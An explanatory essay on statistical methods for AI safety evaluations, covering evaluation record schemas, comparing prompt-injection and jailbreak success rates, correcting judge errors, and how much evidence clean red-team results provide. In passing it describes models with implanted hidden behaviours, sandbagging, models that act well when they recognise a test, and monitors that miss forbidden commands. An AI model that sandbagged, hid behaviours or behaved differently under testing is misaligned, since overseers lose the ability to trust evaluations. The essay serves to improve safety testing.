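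The main objection is that developers may train on published items, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test. The paper replies that publication helps developers filter known items out of their training data, but this works only if they want to filter them out. Its other suggestions are more convincing: holding back some items, releasing them after a delay, or giving access only to verified researchers. Restricted access seems especially suitable for safety tests, whose items may include working attacks. The paper also accepts that publication takes effort, but points out that testers have already paid to generate the responses.

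### A shared format is not a shared meaning

A schema makes differences visible but doesn't remove them. Both LLaMA scores are valid records in Every Eval Ever, and the project doesn't decide which is correct. The scores estimate two different quantities. A reader can see from the harness field why they may differ, but not how much they would differ under one harness.

Records can also look alike but mean different things. Contributors to the July review complained that an average over a whole suite of tests has the same structure as a score on a single test, so software can't reliably distinguish them. They also found the field for the tester's relationship to the developer unclear. If one contributor labels a republished developer score "third party" and another labels the original "first party", a reader may count one test as two independent results.

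A schema also can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. Batzner and colleagues could see from the records that Pythia's published answers were blank, but they had to search HELM's own files and source code to find out why. They never established the cause of some smaller disagreements, because the records didn't contain enough about the software and hardware used to serve the model. Once a developer withdraws a model, researchers can't rerun it to settle such questions.

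### Partial or complete records

Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards accept incomplete records. Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) instead propose a minimum set of materials that authors should supply. In their audit of 55 papers on systems built from language models, 75% lacked controls on randomness and 61% lacked records of intermediate steps.

A public collection is better off accepting partial records. If Ghosh and colleagues had required even their minimal set of fields, they would have kept only 1,763 of their 50,461 results and lost nearly everything that developers reported about their own models. A strict rule might also encourage people to type "unknown" into every compulsory field.

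Missing values can mislead readers when software replaces them with scores. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* rules out estimating missing values, but the tool that converts lm-eval-harness logs for Every Eval Ever records an item without a numerical score as incorrect, with a score of 0. This makes a model look worse than it is on a knowledge test, but on a test where 0 means that an attack failed, it would make missing data count as evidence of safety.

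A safety argument should be stricter, at least about the few results it depends on. The people making it often ran the tests themselves or can ask whoever did, and they can repeat a simple test cheaply. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their collection would cost up to about $370,000, or about $1.60 for each pair of a model and a benchmark. Agent tests and human graders cost far more. If a fact is still missing after asking the testers or repeating the test, the gap belongs in the evidence graph as a defeater.

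### Fields that a safety argument needs

General schemas have developed mainly around capability benchmarks, and some of the facts that matter most for safety have no dedicated field or one that records them poorly.

| Field | Why it matters | What the schemas offer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Resistance to casual users shows little about a skilled attacker | No dedicated field |
| Attempts per goal | The chance of at least one success grows with every attempt | Evaluation Cards checks for the number of attempts only on agent tests |
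| Judge error rates | A judge that misses harmful outputs makes a system look safer than it is | Every Eval Ever and OpenEval can name the judge model and its instructions, but have no dedicated field for how often it is wrong |
| Safeguards active | Filters and monitors can account for much of a good result | No dedicated field |
| Whole system | An agent and its monitor may be separate models | Every Eval Ever describes one model per record, though support for several is planned |
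| Discarded trials | "No failures in 500 trials" means little if the tester threw failed trials away | A count of samples, but no dedicated field for exclusions |

The company could add these facts about its agent in Every Eval Ever's free-form fields. Software can compare them with another tester's entries only if both use the same names and units, so the company should agree on those with its outside testers before testing starts.

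The company's argument could depend on the entry for safeguards. If the monitor was off during the 500 trials, the score of 0 describes the agent alone, and the monitor's 90% catch rate is additional protection. If the monitor was on, it may have stopped forbidden commands before the log counted them, and the company would count the same safeguard twice by citing both results.

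## Checking that two results measure the same quantity

A complete record shows how two tests differed, but someone still has to decide whether their scores are comparable. This question comes up most often with the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals, or sometimes of attempts, that a judge counts as successful. Testers compare these rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a safeguard works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

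Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three. Both figures may be correct, but they don't show that the new drug is better, because they measure survival over different periods.

### What a success rate estimates

To say exactly what a rate estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues use a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

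- The success criteria define which responses count as harmful.
- The goal distribution describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing.
- The conditions cover everything else that shapes an attack, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and number of attempts.

The distribution of goals and the ideal criteria together determine a true probability of success, which is the estimand. A test can only estimate this probability, because it uses a list of sample goals instead of the whole distribution and a judge instead of the ideal criteria.

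For the company's agent, success could mean that the agent changes or deletes anything outside its job. The goals could be the changes an outsider might plausibly want. The conditions could be that the outsider can plant text, has no password and gets 20 attempts, with the monitor on. A tester who left the monitor off would be estimating a different quantity.

Test conditions alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest existing attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. On a system with a graphical interface,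 a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they are meant to estimate (their estimands) and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first requirement conceptual coherence. Running the same test on both systems is not enough, because a developer may have trained one of them on the test questions. The procedures also do not always have to be identical. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both use the same definition of toxic speech.

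Measurement can also fail because the test items don't match the goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests, for which an earlier study had reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any attack. One of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such items is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

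### One attempt or many

If each attempt at a goal has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 0.98.

A published comparison of two attack methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models gave the new method 392 attempts at each request and the established method one. For the new method, its inventors generated eight responses under each of 49 model settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising response for the judge. The new method scored 0.89 and the established one scored 0.31, and the inventors concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 attempts too. The new method might still score higher, but the published scores don't show that it would.

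They also tested plain repetition, without any attack method. They sent each of the 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the model set to give very random outputs, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, also with about 50 attempts, and much lower rates for many of the others. The judges differed, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable either. Still, anyone who proposes a method that needs many attempts should show that it beats plain repetition.

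Papers use the name "attack success rate" for several other quantities as well.

| Quantity | When a goal or attack counts | Why it can exceed the single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | The goal succeeds in one attempt | |
| Any of *K* responses | The goal succeeds at least once in *K* attempts | More chances per goal |
| Any of several settings | The goal succeeds under at least one setting of the model | The best setting can differ from goal to goal |
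| Best single attack, new goals | Only the attack with the highest overall rate counts | The tester chooses among attacks |
| Best single attack, same goals | As above, but on the goals used to develop the attacks | The tester chooses among attacks, and the winner may owe something to luck |

Papers can use the same label for different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for a goal that succeeds at least once, and another used it for the best single attack.

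The formula for converting a single-attempt failure rate into a *K*-attempt rate applies to a single goal, so it can give the wrong result when applied to a test's average over many goals. For example, two models might both fail on 10% of single attempts. One has a 10% chance of failing each attempt on every goal, while the other always fails on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. With ten attempts per goal, the first model fails at least once on about 65% of goals and the second on 10%.

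Real systems fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup> gives an upper bound on the average *K*-attempt rate when *p* is the average single-attempt rate. The curve flattens as *p* rises, so differences between goals can only lower the average *K*-attempt rate. The lower bound is the average single-attempt rate. The upper bound assumes that attempts on the same goal are independent and equally likely to succeed, so an attacker who learns from failures could exceed it.

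Two results that measure different quantities can sometimes still be compared, if one sets a bound on the other. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a test in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts against Anthropic's Opus 5. Sol's 15-attempt rate had to be at least 3.1%, so Opus 5 did better on this test. The same comparison would be misleading for the older Opus 4.8. Its 15-attempt rate of 5.5% looks worse than Sol's 3.1%, but Sol's own 15-attempt rate was 20.0%.

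A more precise conversion needs results for each goal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, count how many of *n* attempts succeed on each goal and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the spread between goals. They then estimate the rate for a larger number of attempts, *N*:

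1 − rate(*N*) ≈ (1 − rate(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many goals are nearly impossible. If α is 0.3, a success rate of 60% at 100 attempts becomes about 80% at 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict rates at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The fit applies only to the attack, model, judge and goals that produced it. The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. One method did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15.

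### Errors by the judge

Even when two tests have the same estimand, the judge can distort the results. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes add TPR × *a* to the reported rate and failures add FPR × (1 − *a*), so:

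expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates in the table follow from their other figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

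System B looks less safe only because the judge is more likely to count its responses as successes. In a study of real models that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, changing the judge reversed which model had the higher success rate. The rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

False positives matter most when harm is rare, as it should be in any system being proved safe. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge catches every harmful response but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. False positives also build up over repeated attempts. If the same judge checked 392 responses per goal and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one response for about 98% of goals, even if the system never did anything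 harmful.

When the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*a* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For System B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, which is correct. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states its main condition, that the TPR must be higher than the FPR.

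People have to label a sample of responses to estimate the judge's two error rates, and relying on a sample adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include that uncertainty in the confidence interval. In one of its examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and gives a model a score of 30%. The corrected score is zero, because a model that got every answer wrong would also score 30%. Narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points would take about 200 labelled answers, even with an unlimited number of test questions.

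Estimating a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model reduces the labelling needed, but it can make a comparison less accurate than the raw scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions on which Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points ahead of Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by that difference, so a small value magnifies any error.

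Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's scores only to refine them, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimator with the most favourable result.

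Correction doesn't help with a score of zero either. If a judge flags nothing and has no false positives, the formula gives zero whether the judge catches 90% of failures or 1%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in transaction agents. It concludes that, without independent human data, a 0% failure rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. The company's result of no forbidden commands in 500 trials therefore depends on how reliably its log checker recognises them.

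### Eight judges, the same responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. It first reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

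They then put 520 harmful requests to two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using two attack methods, and ran eight judges from the reviewed papers on all 2,080 responses. One judge looks for refusal phrases, three are classifiers and four are prompts for GPT-4o. One of the researchers hand-labelled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack and found 48 real successes. The table compares those labels with the results from five of the judges.

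| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Successes missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The human labels show little difference in robustness between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 3 look more than twice as robust as Llama 2, while OpenAI Moderation makes it look less than half as robust. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

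The gaps arose from classifier errors. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 real successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 32 apparent refusals by Llama 3, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons, because it scores the response without the request and flags it based on its subject.

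A correct total doesn't prove that a judge is accurate. The GPT-4o judge with the 1–5 scale matched the human total exactly, but only because its 16 misses and 16 false positives cancelled out. Its rate also depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success rather than from error. The refusal-phrase judge counts any non-refusal as a success, while other judges count only output that could do harm. An obviously absurd story written in reply to a request for fake news is a success under the first definition and a failure under the second. The Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts for a judge's errors in applying the intended definition. If the intended definitions differ between two studies, so do the estimands, and correcting each judge's errors would not remove that difference.

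The exact figures may not carry over to current systems, since the study used old models and English requests from a single dataset. The human labels also came from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. The choice of judge is mainly a risk in close comparisons, because large differences held up much better than small ones. All eight judges rated the stronger attack above the weaker one, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

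### Deciding what to do with two results

The first step is to write down the success criteria, goals and conditions behind each result. This often exposes missing information. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found that Anthropic reported success rates for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no results for hidden-instruction attacks on its Gemini 3 models.

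1. Convert one result if a known formula covers the only difference and the data it needs exist. Different attempt counts call for results on each goal, and judge errors call for a labelled sample from each system.
2. Calculate bounds if only the direction or the maximum size of the difference is known.
3. Rescore the raw outputs if the judges, cutoffs or definitions of harm differ. One judge should score both sets, and people should check a sample from each.
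4. Keep the results as separate premises if they concern different harms, goals or attackers, or if the facts needed for the other options are missing.

Bounds can show that a comparison is inconclusive. Suppose the company finds that planted text makes its agent stray in 2% of single attempts, while an outside tester reports 12% within 20 attempts. The company's own 20-attempt rate could be from 2% to 33%, so the two results are compatible, but the outside test doesn't confirm the company's figure.

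Error bounds can also show which comparisons are reliable. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) considers three differences between test conditions, of 2.3, 7.0 and 16.7 percentage points. If each rate could be wrong by up to five points, a difference could be wrong by up to ten, so only the 16.7-point difference is certain to keep its direction.

Rescoring often takes little work, but it requires saved responses and can't add missing attempts. If one tester tried each goal once and the other tried it 20 times, the results would still differ in the number of attempts even after a shared judge removed the difference in scoring. The testers could compare first attempts alone, provided the second tester logged them separately and didn't change later attacks in response to earlier failures. Otherwise, someone has to rerun the test.

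Results that are not combined can still support the same claim through different sub-claims. If the company can't find out how the outside tester defined success, it should cite the 12% separately and record the missing definition as a defeater.

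## Working out how much one result can show

The company's agent sent no forbidden commands in 500 trials. If an unsafe agent would usually have passed the same test, this result is weak evidence of safety, even if the company counted everything correctly.

### Likelihood ratios and bits

A likelihood ratio measures how well a result separates two hypotheses. For a safety test, it is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by the probability of that result if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the pre-test odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the post-test odds.

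Suppose an unsafe system would pass a test 20% of the time and an acceptable one 80% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. An assessor who started with even odds that the system is unsafe should now put them at 1 to 4, a 20% chance.

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the strength of the evidence in bits. Each bit doubles or halves the odds, so this pass, which changes them by a factor of four, carries two bits. A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses carries none.

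In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) credit the logarithmic measure to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who used it in wartime codebreaking. They also explain why an assessor's confidence in a claim is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. An assessor who was 95% sure before the test may still be 95% sure afterwards, in which case the test contributed nothing.

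### The weight of a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the likelihood ratio for a test that finds no harm at all. The derivation is short:

1. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that one trial finds harm in an unsafe system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one.
2. One trial finds nothing with probability 1 − *q*<sub>1</sub> if the system is unsafe and 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub> if it is acceptable.
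3. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* find nothing is (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> or (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>.
4. The likelihood ratio is therefore [(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

When the test is a fixed list of prompts, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> are the two systems' harm rates. Kaur's main examples use AdvBench, a popular list of 520 harmful prompts, and set the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no harmful responses has a ratio of 0.073, or 3.8 bits. An assessor who began with even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, or 0.38 bits, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 43%.

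For rare harms, *n* clean trials give roughly 1.44 × *n* × (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>) bits of evidence. A harm ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many clean trials to assess equally well. Kaur's sample sizes follow this pattern, again with the acceptable rate assumed to be half the unsafe one.

| What the developer wants from a clean result | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
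|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of "unsafe" fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so all eight are too small for the 0.01% column. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most anyone could feasibly run, which makes the whole last column infeasible. That limit is a judgement about cost, and a developer with a cheap automated test might exceed it.

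How far the odds need to fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the developer should release only when the odds of "unsafe" are at most 1 to 100. A developer starting from even odds would need evidence as strong as that in the bottom row of the table.

### An upper bound on the rate

Another way to report a clean result is to give the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with it. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sheet would have a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives:

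*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 520 clean trials the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The rule of three approximates it as 3/*n*. Calculating the bound doesn't require choosing an unsafe or acceptable rate, so a tester can report it even when people disagree about those rates.

The company's 500 clean trials give a bound of 0.60%. Its claim allows damage in one job in 10,000, so the bound is about 60 times too high. The company would need 29,956 clean trials to reach the threshold. Even then, the bound would apply only to jobs like the ones in the test, and only if the log checker misses nothing.

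A high bound can be good enough for a less demanding claim. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an evaluation method would report signals where none existed. The method reported none in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its false-positive rate. The test passed because this was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance. When the bound is above the tolerance, the claim is unresolved. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, forbids treating an unresolved claim as safe.

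Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than bounding either model's failure rate. According to Kaur, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

People often assume that a single failure is stronger evidence than any number of successes. Kaur calculates when this is true for 520 prompts, again setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate.

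| Unsafe rate | No failures in 520 | Exactly one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards "acceptable" | 2.77 bits towards "acceptable" |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards "acceptable" | 0.88 bits towards "acceptable" |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards "acceptable" | 0.63 bits towards "unsafe" |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards "acceptable" | 0.96 bits towards "unsafe" |

In the first row, an unsafe system would fail about five times in 520 and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure favours the system. Kaur concludes that the result with no failures is the stronger evidence whenever the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. Above 0.27%, however, both results favour the system. The unsafe rate must fall in the narrow range between these figures for the failure to count against the system and the result with no failures to outweigh it.

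Below 0.13%, the failure is stronger evidence. It never provides more than one bit of evidence, because a system with twice the harm rate is only twice as likely to produce any given failure.

This comparison is about how often harm occurs. If the claim is instead that a system never does something, or can't do it, one verified counterexample refutes the claim, but no number of clean trials can prove it. If a red team reproduces a harmful output, and its procedure would produce a false finding only 1% of the time, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of "can do it". If the red team finds nothing, the ratio is close to 1, because it would probably also find nothing in a system that can produce the output but does so very rarely. Kaur warns against comparing these two ratios with the ones for harm rates, because they concern different claims.

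The company sensibly claimed a low rate of damage instead of "never", but 500 trials are still much better at refuting its claim than at supporting it. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing any damage in 500 trials would be about 5%, so one real incident would be a good reason to doubt the claim. Seeing no damage in 500 trials hardly helps to show that the rate is that low.

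### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

Red teams often advertise how frequently they break into systems. That figure is close to *q*<sub>1</sub>, but a developer also needs *q*<sub>0</sub> to weigh a clean result. If a procedure "succeeds" against acceptable systems too, perhaps because its judge flags borderline outputs, the developer learns little when it fails.

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for campaigns, in which a skilled team adapts its attacks as it goes. If a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single clean campaign has a ratio of 0.1/0.9 and carries 3.17 bits. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that if the harm rates were 0.1% for unsafe systems and 0.05% for acceptable ones. If a campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns together carry only 2.92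 bits. If both figures are 90%, a clean campaign carries 0 bits.

A check's detection rate can depend heavily on the kind of behavior it is meant to catch. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistical check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on a test. The check wrongly flags 10% of models that aren't sandbagging. In one setup, it caught 10 of 11 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 2 of 11 with uniform sandbagging. At those rates, the absence of a flag provides 3.3 bits of evidence against targeted sandbagging and 0.14 bits against uniform sandbagging. The 3.3-bit figure is uncertain because catching 10 of 11 runs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 59%, which would reduce the evidence to 1.1 bits.

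### Positive controls

To estimate *q*<sub>1</sub>, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the problem. They run the procedure on it and count how often the procedure finds the problem. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the result.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of a Llama model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator tried to identify each behaviour using various tools. It succeeded on average 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded 22.2% of the time. If the investigator also reported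 the behaviour in 5% of models without it, one audit that found nothing would provide about one bit of evidence against the behaviour for the first group and 0.3 bits for the second.

The value of *q*<sub>1</sub> can also depend heavily on the tool. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 using a tool that generated varied prompts. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, which could raise *q*<sub>0</sub>.

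A control model must actually have the problem testers think it has. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Controls that seldom misbehave make a test look less sensitive than it is. Keeping only the blatant ones can make it look more sensitive than it is, because the test may do worse on subtle problems.

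Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately implanted behaviours, which serve as controls, may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training. A capable model may also notice that it is in a test and behave well. This was the main point on which METR (2026), an independent evaluator, disagreed with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR questioned the sensitivity (*q*<sub>1</sub>) of Anthropic's alignment assessment and pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

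Without a control, a clean result is hard to interpret. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four automated red-teaming services on 46 attack scenarios in real agent applications. The services succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs. These rates do not estimate *q*<sub>1</sub>, because some scenarios may have no weakness to find. But in one scenario, only one of 12 runs got an office assistant to leak a private memo. Anyone who had used just one of the other three services would have got a clean result, even though the agent could leak.

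Instructions affect *q*<sub>1</sub> too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the area of risk named in a red team's instructions affected the harms the team found about as much as changing the model. If the company's red team was told to look for deleted files, the absence of stolen passwords from its findings is very weak evidence against password theft.

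### What counts as one trial

All these formulas need the number of independent trials, which may be much smaller than the number of prompts. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run one campaign. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed. Counting the probes as 100 trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

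The problem also affects fixed lists, because testers often write many versions of the same prompt or collect several answers to each one. Results within such a cluster tend to agree. The standard correction gives an effective sample size:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. The effective sample size falls from the number of trials when ρ is 0 to the number of clusters when ρ is 1. With 25 prompts per cluster, a correlation of 0.1 cuts it to 29% of the number of trials.

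Real correlations are often higher. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule averaged about 0.9, so the full set of questions was worth only around 130 independent ones. Accounting for this raised the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and the benchmark could no longer separate the three leading models.

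Repeating a question adds limited information, because the effective number of answers per question can never exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The effective sample size also depends on what the analyst estimates. In one dataset in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

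If the company built its 500 trials from 50 jobs with ten versions of each, a correlation of 0.1 would give an effective sample of 263 and raise the upper bound from 0.60% to about 1.1%. At a correlation of 1, the bound would be 5.8%. Using the effective size in the formula for the bound is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends a model that represents the clusters directly. With either method, the company can't estimate the correlation from a test in which every trial had the same outcome, so it would have to take a value from a control or an earlier version of the agent, or assume a cautious one.

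A result can be ambiguous when it's unclear what was counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. As a rate per prompt, that is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% (one for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all five). The rate per response would be more useful than the rate per prompt, because users receive individual responses.

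### How much depends on the assumptions

How much evidence a test with no failures provides depends on which two failure rates are compared, and Kaur's factor of two between them is only one possible choice. With the unsafe rate set at 1% and no failures in 520 prompts, the evidence is 3.8 bits if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, 7.5 bits if it is zero, and 0.76 bits if it is 0.9%. A developer could make the same result look about ten times as strong by setting the acceptable rate at zero instead of 0.9%.

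The choice can even reverse what a result supports. Bloomfield and Rushby retell an example of Good's about the claim that all ravens are black. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds, and the other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so seeing a black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black. They advise against making a numerical score a rigid test of evidence, and prefer to use such calculations to explore how a judgement changes with its assumptions.

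The assumed harm rates need the same scrutiny. Kaur describes the rates used to estimate statistical power as "defensible rather than authoritative", because developers publish few real ones. AdvBench looks adequate for a harm with a 1% rate but far too small for one with a 0.01% rate, so a developer who chooses 1% because it suits the test has simply assumed that the test is adequate. A safer approach is to start from the rate that the decision requires, as the company did with its one job in 10,000, and then check whether the test is large enough.

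Independence is the hardest assumption to check. If a model recognises that it is being tested and decides to behave well throughout, 10,000 clean answers may show little more than that one decision. Adaptive attackers might find rare harms with far fewer trials than the table requires, and Kaur treats whether they can as the most important open question about the limits.

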